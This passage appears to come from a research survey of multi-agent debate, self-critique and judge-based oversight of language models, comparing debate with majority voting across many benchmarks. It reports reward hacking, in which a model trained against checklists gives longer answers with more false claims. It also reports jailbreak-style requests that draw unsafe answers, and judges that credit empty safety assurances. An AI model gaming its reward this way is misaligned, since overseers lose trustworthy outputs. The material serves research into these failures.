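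The lessons seem to matter more than the discussion. In a simpler debate without the questioner, going from one round to three lowered the share of unsafe answers to direct requests from 36.8% to 28.9%, while adding lessons lowered it to 16.5% in a single round. Lessons from one set of requests also helped on another. When Qwen answered alone, lessons from HarmBench lowered its share of unsafe answers to requests designed to get around safety training from 41.5% to 6.5%.

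The experiment favours debate with lessons over self-critique in two ways. LlamaGuard selected the debates that needed a lesson and also scored the results, so the lessons may partly teach the debaters what LlamaGuard accepts. LlamaGuard's labels matched human labels on 87% of 315 answers. The debaters also had lessons from GPT-4o-mini, while the models that criticised themselves had no outside help. Asad and colleagues checked whether the lessons made the models refuse too much. The share of harmless requests that look harmful that each model in group A answered changed by less than one percentage point.

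In another version, the program turned lessons into rules that reject matching requests before the debaters answer. Screening requests this way, rather than correcting answers, lowered the share of unsafe answers on HarmBench to 3.6% in group A and 0.2% in group B.

### Opposition between roles

Constitutional oversight is adversarial only in a loose sense. In the first stage of Bai and colleagues' method, the same model writes the answer and the critique in one conversation, and it is neither rewarded for finding a fault nor penalized for admitting one. In judged debate, by contrast, one side wins only if the other loses. The second stage of the method has no opposing sides either, since the feedback model only compares two answers.

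Switching a model from helper to critic can be enough to reveal a problem in its answer. In one of Bai and colleagues' examples, the model tells a user how to get into a neighbour's wifi. When the program then asks it to look for harm in its answer, it responds that doing this would invade the neighbour's privacy. The model evidently had the knowledge to recognise the problem but was acting as a helper. This may explain why self-critique works better for harm than for reasoning, where a model that makes an error often lacks the knowledge to recognise it.

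The strongest opposition in these experiments comes from the people and models that write requests to provoke harmful answers. In RedDebate, opposition between the models answering such requests had mixed results. Asad and colleagues tried a debate in which a "devil" attacks every answer, safe or not, and an "angel" defends it. On HarmBench, 24.9% of group A's answers were unsafe in this debate, compared with 28.8% when the models simply exchanged answers. In group B, the devil and angel raised the figure from 34.7% to 36.4%. This version also turned more safe answers into unsafe ones than any other version.

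The questioner, which takes no side, did better than the devil and angel in both groups. But GPT-4o-mini played the questioner, while the small debaters played the devil and angel, so the stronger model may explain some of the difference.

### Vague, conflicting and missing principles

Principles against anything harmful or unethical leave a lot to the critic's judgement. When Bai and colleagues trained their assistant for too long, its answers became too harsh or included stock reassurances. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, it rejected the idea but also told the user that they were valued. Bai and colleagues rewrote the principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help, though they judged this only by reading the answers.

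Principles can also conflict. Bai and colleagues give an example in which a user asks how to steal from a grocery store. In the first revision, the model advises against theft and suggests food banks. In the third critique, it calls for a stronger warning and a statement that theft is illegal, which the answer already contained. In the fourth, it says that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, and it then removes it. Because each critique uses only one principle, no critique weighs the two concerns against each other.

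Bai and colleagues found that drawing from 16 principles in the second stage made the preference model more robust than using one principle throughout, but this doesn't show that a longer list resolves conflicts between principles. Weighted checklists make the trade-offs explicit, but somebody has to choose the weights, and Gunjal and colleagues found that fixed weights can be brittle. Anthropic's current constitution relies more on judgement and reserves firm rules for a few cases. This is less rigid than a list, but it makes it harder to check whether an answer complies.

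More specific criteria can still leave out something important. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B model on medical questions, using a strong judge to score its answers against checklists. They then compared its answers from before and after training. Three leading models preferred the new answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the checklist. Without it, they preferred the old answers on 78.4%. The table shows the average change in their ratings without the checklist, on a scale from 1 to 7.

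| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the checklists explain this. In a sample of 500 checklists, about 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way an answer can go wrong. The researchers didn't test whether adding more penalties would solve the problem.

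### Shared blind spots

A model that fails to detect harm in its own answer may miss it again as a critic, which often happened with Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5. Researchers usually address this by adding a different model. Zhang used GPT-4o for the second stage, and Asad and colleagues kept LlamaGuard separate from the debaters in case the debaters all made the same mistake. Their debates also corrected more unsafe answers when the first answers differed more in meaning.

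A stronger judge makes fewer errors but may make the same kinds. Mahmoud and colleagues examined 53,447 cases in which a judge marked a criterion as met and all three models on a reference panel disagreed. The weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, made about seven times as many of these errors as the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each type were almost identical. In 36.0% of cases, the answer met only part of the criterion. In 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something the answer never stated, and in 29.4% it accepted a related point in place of the required one. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a similar error, in which judges give high scores to general safety advice and empty assurances that lack the required content.

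Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these errors reflect a basic difficulty in checking answers against written criteria. However, both judges come from OpenAI, so their errors might also be similar because of related training. The panel of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic caught the errors, which supports using judges from different developers. Errors that the whole panel shares would not appear in these counts.

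## How peer debate works

Peer debate starts with several answers, while helper-critic loops and constitutional oversight work on one at a time. Most later versions of peer debate modify the procedure Du and colleagues introduced in 2023.

### The procedure

With *N* instances and *R* rounds, the procedure has four steps:

1. A program sends the question to each instance separately. Each instance writes out its reasoning and an answer. This is round 1.
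2. The program shows each instance the full responses of all the others and asks for an updated answer.
3. Once every instance has replied, the program repeats step 2 with the new responses until it has completed *R* rounds.
4. The program returns the most common final answer.

For a school math problem, the first prompt asks the instance to solve the problem and explain its reasoning. Later prompts list the other instances' solutions, ask the instance to use them as additional information, and repeat the problem. They don't ask it to object to those solutions or defend its own.

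Let *M* be the model, *x* the question and *y*(*i*, *r*) the response of instance *i* in round *r*. In round 1, *y*(*i*, 1) = *M*(*x*). In each later round,

*y*(*i*, *r*) = *M*(*x*, *y*(*i*, *r* − 1), all *y*(*j*, *r* − 1) with *j* ≠ *i*).

All instances update from the previous round's responses, so the order in which the program calls them makes no difference.

### A correction and a wrong majority

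In one of the problems that Du and colleagues used, butter costs $4 a pound, and each pound bought at full price entitles the customer to another at half price. The task is to find the price of six pounds. Three pounds cost $4 each and three cost $2 each, so the total is $18. The table shows two invented debates on this problem.

| | Instance A | Instance B | Instance C | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
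| First debate, round 1 | $18 | $18 | $12 | $18 |
| First debate, round 2 | $18 | $18 | $18 | $18 |
| Second debate, round 1 | $18 | $12 | $12 | $12 |
| Second debate, round 2 | $12 | $12 | $12 | $12 |

In the first debate, C treats every second pound as free. It then reads two solutions that price it at $2, checks the offer again and corrects its answer. A vote after round 1 would also have returned $18, so the debate corrected C but didn't change the result.

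In the second debate, B and C both treat the second pound as free. A sees that their solutions agree and replaces its correct answer with theirs. Majority voting would also have given the wrong answer, but with a 2–1 split instead of unanimous agreement.

Debate can also find an answer that a vote would miss. Du and colleagues asked three instances to calculate 8 + 14 × 15 + 20 − 3 × 26. Their first answers were 236, −214 and 210, all wrong. In round 2, all three gave the correct answer, 160.

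### Calls and reading

With *N* instances and *R* rounds, the procedure takes *N* × *R* calls to the model, so three instances and two rounds take six calls. If each instance reads the responses of *k* peers, and each response is *L* tokens long, the instances together read *N* × *k* × *L* tokens of these responses in every round after the first. When every instance reads every other, *k* = *N* − 1, so the amount of text read grows faster than the number of calls as instances are added.

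If each response is 300 tokens long, three instances read a total of 1,800 tokens of each other's work per round. Six instances read 9,000, because there are twice as many readers and each reads five responses instead of two. If each of the six read only two peers' responses, the total would be 3,600.

Each extra round adds to the number of tokens the instances read. If the program shows only the latest responses, three instances debating for four rounds read a total of 5,400 tokens of peer responses. If it keeps all earlier rounds in the prompt, they read 10,800 tokens, because they read one set of responses in round 2, two in round 3 and three in round 4.

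Counting only the text that the instances write leaves out the prompts they have to read. In Du and colleagues' experiments on GSM8K, debate produced an average of 524 tokens per question, fewer than the 660 for a vote with the same number of calls. They also had a model condense the other responses into a single summary, which shortened the prompts. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 85% to 87%, though the difference could be due to chance.

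### The original results

Du and colleagues mainly tested GPT-3.5, with three instances debating for two rounds. The table shows accuracy in per cent. In the reflection baseline, one instance checks its own answer once.

| Task | One answer | Reflection | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with six numbers | 67.0 | 72.1 | 75.0 | 81.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 77.0 | 75.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
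| MMLU (academic subjects) | 63.9 | 57.7 | 67.0 | 71.1 |
| Naming a legal chess move | 29.3 | 38.8 | 36.0 | 45.2 |
| Biographies of computer scientists | 66.0 | 68.3 | – | 73.8 |

The 2024 conference version of the paper counts the independent answers as round 1 and takes the vote over six answers. By this count, debate and the vote each took six calls, rather than nine for debate and three for the vote.

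Every task except the biographies had only 100 questions, so debate's four-point lead over the vote is weak evidence. Debate also led by five and eight points on two further samples of 100 GSM8K problems, but the vote scored higher in Huang and colleagues' larger replication.

Instances benefit from seeing each other's reasoning as well as their answers. When they saw only each other's final answers, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 81.6% on GSM8K and from 71.1% to 63.0% on MMLU, where it was no better than one instance answering once. Without the reasoning, an instance can count how many peers disagree with it but can't check their reasoning for errors.

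### Opposed roles and a judge

Liang, He and colleagues (2023) designed a more adversarial debate in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*. They had found that once a model is confident in an answer, reflecting on it produces no new ideas, even if the answer is wrong. They called this degeneration of thought. In their version, one instance gives an answer, a second argues against it, and a judge manages the exchange and decides the final answer.

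The opposition guarantees that one instance proposes an alternative, even when all instances would otherwise make the same mistake. It also forces an instance to argue against correct answers. Liang and colleagues found that a modest level of opposition worked best, and that a model may not judge fairly when the debaters are different models.

Du and colleagues compared the two designs using GPT-3.5. The version with opposed roles scored 61.0% on GSM8K and 46.0% on MMLU, lower than a single model answering alone on both. This version was a rival to their own method, so they may not have tested it at its best. But the result fits Chen and colleagues' later finding that assigning models opposing sides adds little and that trying to win does harm.

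The instances can have different roles without taking opposing sides. When Du and colleagues told them to act as a professor, a doctor and a mathematician, accuracy on MMLU rose from 71.1% to 74.2%, again on only 100 questions.

### Who reads whom

Motger and colleagues found that most debate systems let every instance read every other, and that developers do this by convention rather than because they have compared the alternatives. *PEAR* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares them in debates with five instances and five rounds, using six models and four sets of questions. The table shows accuracy averaged over all 24 combinations of model and question set.

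| Layout | Who reads whom | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Everyone reads everyone | 69.0% |
| Star | Messages pass through one central instance | 67.4% |
| Chain | Messages pass along a line | 68.1% |
| Ring | Messages pass around a circle | 67.9% |
| Random | The program draws new peers for each instance every round | 69.0% |
| PEAR | The program chooses two peers for each instance every round | 74.8% |

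The four fixed layouts were within two points of each other in accuracy. A chain used about 24,800 tokens per question and the full layout about 36,700, so reading fewer peers saved about a third of the tokens with little loss of accuracy. In a chain or a star, one instance can gain influence because of its position, whether or not its answer is right.

In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) also found no consistent advantage in having every instance read all the others. On four sets of competition-style math problems, Qwen3-4B averaged 52.9% with full reading and 53.5% when each instance read only some of the others. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B did better with full reading, at 33.6% compared with 31.3%.

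### Confidence and targeted critiques

In the original procedure, a guess and a carefully checked solution look equally important to the reader. The PEAR system asks each instance to rate its confidence from 1 (mostly guessing) to 5 (every step checked and all alternatives ruled out). It also replaces general reading with critiques addressed to a particular instance. After five instances have answered alone, each round has four steps:

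1. The program decides which two instances will criticise each answer, making ten critiques in all.
2. Each critic looks for the first incorrect step in the other instance's reasoning and proposes a correction.
3. The receiver accepts or rejects each critique, gives a reason, and updates its answer and its confidence.
4. The program updates a record of each critic's influence, which is the average of its previous influence and the share of its critiques that receivers have just accepted.

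A majority vote follows the last round. To choose the critics in step 1, the program scores possible arrangements by

0.4*T* − 0.7*I* − 0.7*L*.

*T* is the share of critiques that would go from a confident instance (confidence of 4 or 5) to an unsure one (3 or below) with a different answer. *I* is the average past influence of the critics, and *L* is a penalty for critics with a confidence of 1 or 2. The program then draws an arrangement at random, favouring those with high scores.

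Each critique from a confident dissenter to an unsure instance adds 0.04 to the score, while one from an instance guessing subtracts 0.07. An instance that has already persuaded many others gets fewer chances to criticise, even if it was right. Feng and colleagues accept this drawback to stop one persuasive but mistaken instance from misleading the whole group.

Most of the benefit seems to come from preserving correct answers. On the open-weight models, each PEAR update corrected 33.9% of wrong answers and made 9.6% of right ones wrong, compared with 32.6% and 11.8% for the full layout.

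The size of the improvement is uncertain. The averages in the table come from samples of 100 or 200 questions. On the complete TruthfulQA and MATH-500 sets, PEAR beat the best fixed layout by only 0.8 to 3.9 points with the two models tested. The paper also reports two different scores for Qwen2.5-14B on the complete MATH-500 set, 44.2% and 48.6%.

Feng and colleagues limited every reply to 512 tokens, which probably cut off some long solutions. Each round of debate gives an instance more room to work, so debate's large lead over a single answer (55.5% on average) may come partly from that extra room. The limit has less effect on the comparison between debate layouts.

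Self-reported confidence may also be unreliable. When Du and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 how confident it was, it reported high confidence in every answer, including ones on which its copies disagreed. PEAR instructs the instances not to rate their confidence 4 or 5 by default, but an instance that is confidently wrong would still gain influence.

### When to stop

The simplest rule is to stop the debate after a fixed number of rounds. Du and colleagues found that accuracy on arithmetic kept rising through four rounds. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy rose at first and then fell on three of their four problem sets.

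Liu and colleagues explain this with a model in which each instance keeps a tally of evidence for every possible answer. Let *p* be the share of the tally that supports the right answer. If the peers are on average as likely to be right as the instance itself, counting their answers leaves *p* unchanged on average. Only examining their reasoning can raise it. The expected increase in one round is

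δ / (*S* + *C*),

where *S* is the amount of evidence already in the tally, *C* is the amount added in the round, and δ measures how much better the instance's own examination favours the right answer than its existing belief does. With *S* = 10, *C* = 5 and δ = 0.5, *p* rises by 3.3 percentage points in the first round. The tally then holds 15 units, so the next increase is 2.5 points, and the one after that is 2.0.

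Meanwhile, the instances read increasingly similar material and their answers become more alike, which weakens the final vote. If ρ is the correlation between their answers, *N* instances count for about

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Five instances with a correlation of 0.5 are worth fewer than two.

A program can also stop the debate when all instances agree. In one case that Feng and colleagues describe, all five instances agreed after one round of critiques, and the ten critiques of the next round changed nothing, so stopping early would have saved those calls. But if the agreed answer is wrong, stopping removes the chance to correct it. Liang and colleagues don't fix the length of the debate in advance, and they report that stopping at the right time was necessary for good performance.

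The wording of the prompt affects how soon the instances agree. Du and colleagues told GPT-3.5 either to base its updated answer on the other instances' opinions or to treat those opinions as additional advice. After three rounds on GSM8K, agreement was 96.1% with the first wording and 92.3% with the second. With the second wording, the instances took longer to reach the right answer but their final accuracy was higher, so quick agreement isn't a good measure of a debate's success.

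### Training a model to take part

Developers usually train reasoning models to solve problems alone, so the models get no practice in comparing their solutions with someone else's. Liu and colleagues provide that practice by having a model debate its own answers:

1. The model answers a math problem eight times, and a program marks each answer as right or wrong. Problems on which all eight answers are right or all are wrong are of no use and drop out.
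2. The program picks two of the answers, either at random or by taking one example each of the most common and second most common answers.
3. It presents one as the model's own earlier solution and the other as a different agent's. The prompt asks the model to find where they conflict, identify the faulty steps, and switch if the other solution is right.
4. The model writes several new solutions, which the program marks in the same way. Reinforcement learning then uses both the first answers and the new solutions.

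The table compares this method, using the two most common answers, with the same reinforcement learning without debate. Five instances each answered alone, then debated for one round. The scores are averages over MATH-500, AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, all sets of competition problems.

| Model and training | Vote on first answers | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, standard | 32.8% | 33.6% |
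| Qwen2.5-3B, self-debate | 34.1% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, standard | 52.8% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, self-debate | 54.2% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, standard | 54.2% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, self-debate | 56.7% | 61.6% |

A round of debate made almost no difference with standard training but added 1.7 to 4.9 points with self-debate training, which also improved the first answers. The vote used half as many calls as the debate, so these gains don't show that debate is the better use of computation.

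The average also gives the small AIME sets as much weight as the 500 problems of MATH-500, where debate raised the trained Qwen3-8B only from 88.0% to 88.2%.

Self-debate training requires extra computation, but this doesn't seem to explain the improvement. A version of Qwen3-4B trained for 125 steps instead of 200 used less computation than the standard model and still reached 55.8% after debate. Self-debate training also made Qwen3-4B's revisions more reliable. Changes from wrong to right rose from 5.3% to 9.4%, while changes from right to wrong fell from 3.3% to 2.2%.

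The critiques themselves improved less clearly. After self-debate training, a judge model's rating of their specificity rose from 0.69 to 0.91 out of 2, but its rating of their correctness rose only from 0.78 to 0.88 out of 3. As in Critique-RL, the reward does not depend on the reasons given.

*MADA-RL* (Pulici, Chu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains separate instances as generators and critics. Three generators answer a question, then three critics read all the answers and each write a new one. The critics are more like the revising instances in peer debate than like a critic that only lists errors.

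The training signal rewards a critic most for being right when the generators are wrong. Apart from a small adjustment for length, it is

2 × (*c* − *g*),

where *c* is 1 if the critic's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *g* is the share of generators that were right. If all three generators are wrong, a critic earns 2 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If all three are right, it earns 0 for a right answer and −2 for a wrong one. A critic therefore gains nothing by repeating an answer that everyone already has, but loses heavily by spoiling it.

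Pulici and colleagues started from a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. With six calls per question each, the untrained model averaged 39.9% on five sets of math problems and the trained group averaged 41.9%. The trained generators alone scored 36.7%, barely more than the original model's 36.1%, so most of the improvement appeared only when the critics took part.

The evidence that the special training signal caused this is weaker. Critics trained with an ordinary reward reached 41.1%, and the difference of 0.8 points was not statistically significant. The trained critics corrected the generators' consensus on 19.6% of questions, but another version of the same model did so on 19.3% without any training for debate. A third version, DeepScaleR, which had trained alone on much more data, scored 44.3% when copies of it filled all six roles. Pulici and colleagues did not compare their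 system with a vote using the same amount of computation.

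## Whether debate beats voting at the same cost

In both peer debate and majority voting, several model instances first answer a question alone. Debate then uses the remaining calls to have the instances discuss their answers, while voting can use them to collect more answers. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, argue that the discussion adds nothing on average and that the final vote produces most of debate's gains. In later experiments, debate's results against voting range from a clear loss to a lead of a few points.

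### A model in which debate is neutral

Choi and colleagues represent an instance's belief as a count for each possible answer. To respond, the instance draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution centred on each answer's share of the total count, then draws an answer from those probabilities. Overall, the chance of each answer equals its share, so an instance with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one is right with probability 0.6.

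In each round of debate, the instance reads the group's latest answers and adds 1 to the matching count for each. Suppose its counts are 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, and it reads five answers, each right with probability 0.6. On average, three are right and two are wrong, so its counts become 6 and 4, and its belief in the right answer stays at 0.6.

The general case works the same way. If the counts add up to *S*, the right answer's share is *p*, and the instance reads *N* answers, its expected belief afterwards is

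(*pS* + *pN*) / (*S* + *N*) = *p*.

Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value. The belief can still change in a particular debate, rising to 0.8 if all five answers are right or falling to 0.3 if all five are wrong. The gains and losses cancel out on average, in this round and in every later one.

When each answer has a 0.6 chance of being right, a majority vote of five independent answers is right 68% of the time. If the five instances in this example debate for one round before voting, the vote's accuracy falls slightly, to 67%, because they now share the same evidence and tend to go wrong together. Using four more calls for independent answers would have raised it to 73%. Debate has the opposite effect when the right answer starts out less likely than the wrong one. With counts of 2 for the right answer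 and 3 for the wrong one, a round of debate raises the vote's accuracy from 32% to 33%.

The theorem assumes that each instance reads answers from instances whose average belief equals its own. This holds when all instances are identical and read all the answers, but not necessarily in a ring or a group of different models. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) adds that the proof needs a fixed list of possible answers, so it doesn't cover tasks such as writing a story.

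Choi and colleagues also prove that a vote becomes almost certain to pick the right answer as the number of instances grows, provided that the right answer is the most likely one. If there are four options and the right answer is 20 percentage points more likely than the next, this guarantee applies only to groups of more than 100, so the support for voting in groups of five comes from experiments.

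### Choi and colleagues' experiments

Choi and colleagues tested groups of five instances on seven sets of questions, covering arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, logic, common sense and the choice of the more helpful or harmless text. The table shows average accuracy.

| Model | One answer | Best form of debate | Vote of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

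The vote used five calls and the debates at least ten, so voting won at a lower cost.

For Qwen, voting's lead over debate comes entirely from mathematics. Voting scored 99.0% on arithmetic and 94.0% on GSM8K, compared with 76.0% and 88.7% for the best form of debate. On the other five test sets, debate averaged 70.3% and voting 69.1%. For Llama, voting's lead extended to those five sets, where it was 1.5 points ahead.

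To test the theorem, Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of individual instances from round to round and found it essentially flat. This holds for most sets, but Qwen's accuracy on formal logic fell from 49.4% to 40.5% over five rounds. On arithmetic, Qwen scored 81.4% when it answered alone, but its instances scored only 54.0% in the first recorded round of debate. Losses this large suggest that debate did harm in these cases, which a model in which debate is neutral doesn't predict.

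The way a program reads the answers can change whether debate or voting wins. When Choi and colleagues told every instance of Qwen to put its final answer in a fixed format, voting beat debate on GSM8K by 94.0% to 88.7%. When they used the answer-reading method of Du and colleagues, which missed many correct answers, debate won by 75.3% to 67.0%. Some of debate's early success may therefore have come from tidier formatting in later rounds.

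They also tried to break the neutrality by protecting correct answers. In one version, an instance that gives the right answer keeps it for the rest of the debate. This raised Qwen's average to 82.9% after five rounds, but the method needs the answer key and prevents any instance from switching from a right answer to a wrong one.

Two practical versions use the majority answer in place of the answer key. In the first, an instance keeps its answer if it matches the previous round's majority. In the second, an instance adopts the majority answer with 30% probability and otherwise responds as usual. With two rounds, both versions raised Qwen's average from about 73% to 76%, still slightly below the plain vote. They appear to help by making debate more like voting.

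### Where reasons count

The counting rule adds 1 for each answer, whether it is a careful proof or a guess. The theorem should therefore not hold wherever a good argument influences a model more than a bad one.

In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this directly, using debates whose first answers included both right and wrong ones. They collected the reasoning behind each kind of answer, deleted every stated answer from it, and matched the passages for right and wrong answers for length. They then showed the passages to an instance in the same debate and measured how strongly it favoured the right answer over the alternative.

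Correct reasoning moved the models further towards the right answer in all four combinations of model and question set. The difference in log odds ranged from 2.0 to 5.5, and a difference of 2.0 makes the odds of the right answer about seven times as high. Because the passages contained no answers to count, the models must have responded to the reasoning itself. The test used only questions on which the first answers disagreed, so it doesn't show how often correct reasoning has a chance to change an answer in a debate.

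Models differ in how well they use debate. Zhao and colleagues found that debate among instances of Qwen2.5-3B behaved much as the theorem predicts, while the newer Qwen3-4B stayed ahead of the initial vote from round to round. Liu and colleagues produced a similar change through self-debate training.

Weighting answers by confidence could also give debate an advantage. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* that belief in the right answer rises on average if instances weight each answer by its author's confidence and confident answers are more often right. Suppose an instance starts with the earlier counts of 3 and 2, then adds three right answers weighted 1.2 each and two wrong ones weighted 0.8 each. Its belief in the right answer rises from 0.60 to 6.6/10.2, or about 0.65. Models tend to be overconfident, so Zhu and colleagues had to train theirs to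 report confidence more accurately.

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a second proof, from 2025, that debate raises expected accuracy if the group already has a response that strongly fits the right answer. The two proofs reach different conclusions but are compatible, because they make different assumptions about how an instance uses what it reads.

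### How much a debate can recover

For debate to beat a vote on the same first answers, it has to find right answers that the vote missed. Zhao and colleagues write its gain as

*HR* + *MI* − *VL*.

*V* is the share of questions that the first vote gets right, and *L* is the share of those that are wrong after debate. *H* is the share of questions that the first vote gets wrong even though at least one instance was initially right, and *R* is the share of those that debate corrects. *M* is the share of questions that no instance initially got right, and *I* is the share of those that debate corrects.

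Suppose the vote is right on 70% of questions, the vote is wrong but at least one instance is right on another 12%, and no instance is right on the remaining 18%. A debate that recovers half of the 12% gains 6 points. If it also solves 5% of the questions that no instance got right, it gains another 0.9 points. If it changes 4% of the vote's correct answers to wrong ones, it loses 2.8 points, which leaves a net gain of 4.1.

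One group in the study with similar results consisted of four versions of Qwen3-4B with small random changes to their weights, chosen because they tended to solve different questions. On 300 questions from a corrected version of MMLU, the first vote scored 72.3%, and at least one member was right on 84.0%. After five rounds the group scored 76.3%, so debate gained 4.0 of the 11.7 points available. By then, the share of questions that at least one member got right had also fallen to 76.3%, so no member had the right answer to any question the group got wrong.

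Zhao and colleagues also compared ordinary debate among four identical instances with a vote among 20 answers, using roughly matched budgets. With Qwen3-4B, debate averaged 74.8% and the vote 71.6%. With OLMo-3-7B, the figures were 60.1% for debate and 58.2% for the vote.

These leads come mostly from a few sets of questions. The average gives equal weight to eight sets, including five with only 60 questions each. On one of these, about moral scenarios, Qwen's debate scored 50.0% and the vote 30.0%, which accounts for 2.5 points of Qwen's 3.2-point lead. OLMo's lead comes from computer science and accounting, and the vote was slightly ahead on the other six sets combined.

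### Five debate methods and a simpler prompt

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* They tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Each debate used about six calls, while the basic baseline, a single chain-of-thought answer, used one.

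No method significantly beat chain-of-thought in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. Liang and colleagues' method, which uses opposed roles and a judge, never did. It and two other methods corrected many wrong answers but also changed many right ones to wrong. The simpler methods made fewer changes of either kind.

The low win rates partly reflect the prompts. Zhang and colleagues' implementation of the original procedure by Du and colleagues didn't ask the instances to reason step by step, while the rival prompt did. Zhang and colleagues then ran a further test with this instruction added to the debate. The table shows accuracy in per cent with GPT-4o mini. The last row also uses Llama 3.1 70B, and the last column averages the seven non-programming benchmarks.

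| Method | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 65.3 | 91.1 | 71.7 | 74.0 |
| One chain-of-thought answer | 80.7 | 93.6 | 72.9 | 79.0 |
| Vote among such answers | 82.1 | 95.7 | 74.0 | 80.4 |
| Debate | 74.7 | 94.9 | 75.4 | 77.7 |
| Debate with chain-of-thought | 84.1 | 94.7 | 75.4 | 80.5 |
| The same debate with mixed models | 87.3 | 96.0 | 74.8 | 82.1 |

With the better prompt, debate beat a single chain-of-thought answer and matched the vote. The study is therefore good evidence that published debate methods were compared against weak baselines, but weaker evidence that debate itself is useless.

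Mixing models was the most promising change. For each response, the program chose GPT-4o mini or Llama 3.1 70B at random. Without the chain-of-thought instruction, Du and colleagues' method then averaged 76.7% across the nine benchmarks, compared with 74.3% when GPT-4o mini debated itself and 69.9% when Llama did.

Zhang and colleagues report that the mixed debate beat the two models' average chain-of-thought score by 5.8%. But GPT-4o mini alone averaged 77.0% with chain-of-thought, slightly more than the mixed debate. The mixed version with chain-of-thought scored 82.1%, compared with 80.4% for a vote among GPT-4o mini's answers. The study has no baseline that takes a vote among answers from both models, which would show whether the exchange contributed to this gain.

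### A larger model with matched computing time

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) make the best case for interaction in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*. They tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and varied the number of model instances and rounds. They compared methods at the same estimated computing time, up to about 20 times that of a single answer.

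Their comparison includes mixture-of-agents, a relative of debate. Several instances answer the question in a first layer. Each instance in the next layer reads all of those answers and combines them into a new one. This repeats until a single instance writes the final answer, without a vote. Instances see answers only from the previous layer, so the prompts don't grow with each layer.

| Method | Best set-up | Accuracy |
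|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | One answer | 64.3% |
| Majority vote | 10 answers | 68.7% |
| Peer debate | 4 instances, 2 rounds | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-agents | 5 instances, 4 layers | 71.4% |

Self-refinement, in which one instance criticises and rewrites its own answer, consistently scored below the single answer despite costing more.

Debate became more accurate as instances were added, up to four, and less accurate beyond that. Extra rounds made groups of two worse and had no noticeable effect on larger groups. Mixture-of-agents usually worked best with one more instance than layers. Wunderlich and colleagues recommend voting when the budget is at most three times the cost of a single answer.

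Extra computation helped more on harder questions, with difficulty measured by how often the model solved a question in 20 attempts. Across all methods, using 15 to 20 times as much computation raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points on easy questions, 8.5 on medium ones and 9.0 on hard ones, where accuracy rose from 8.4% to 17.4%.

Using a bigger model was a better use of computation than using a bigger group. No arrangement of Llama 3.1 8B reached 53% accuracy, even when it used more computation than a single answer from the 70B model. In mixture-of-agents, using the 8B model only for the final answer lowered accuracy from 71.4% to 69.6%, while using it for all the earlier answers lowered accuracy to 52.9%, so a strong model giving the final answer couldn't make up for weak earlier answers.

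### Which questions debate changes

A method can lead by a few points on average and still do worse on many individual questions. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) compares a single answer, a vote among three answers and a debate of seven model calls, question by question. Each method may generate at most 960 tokens. In the debate, two model instances each write an opening answer, a rebuttal and a closing statement before a moderator decides.

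| Model and questions | One answer | Vote of three | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MuSiQue | 39.7% | 40.3% | 43.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B, MuSiQue | 48.3% | 49.0% | 47.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 81.3% | 83.3% | 60.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B, GSM8K | 90.7% | 74.7% | 79.3% |

On MuSiQue, where questions require combining facts from several passages, debate beat voting only for Llama, and that comparison was uneven. Llama's three votes used a median of 26 tokens in total, too few for much reasoning, while the debates used 518. On GSM8K, the debaters had only 192 tokens for their opening solutions, which may have been too few. Ministral's poor voting result on GSM8K probably reflects a sampling temperature unsuited to arithmetic.

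The next table groups the 300 MuSiQue questions by how many of the three votes agreed. "Fixed" means the vote was wrong and debate was right, and "broken" means the reverse.

| Votes | Llama: questions | Fixed | Broken | Ministral: questions | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 127 | 17 | 18 | 98 | 5 | 8 |
| Two agree | 99 | 14 | 17 | 109 | 8 | 16 |
| All differ | 74 | 16 | 2 | 93 | 14 | 9 |

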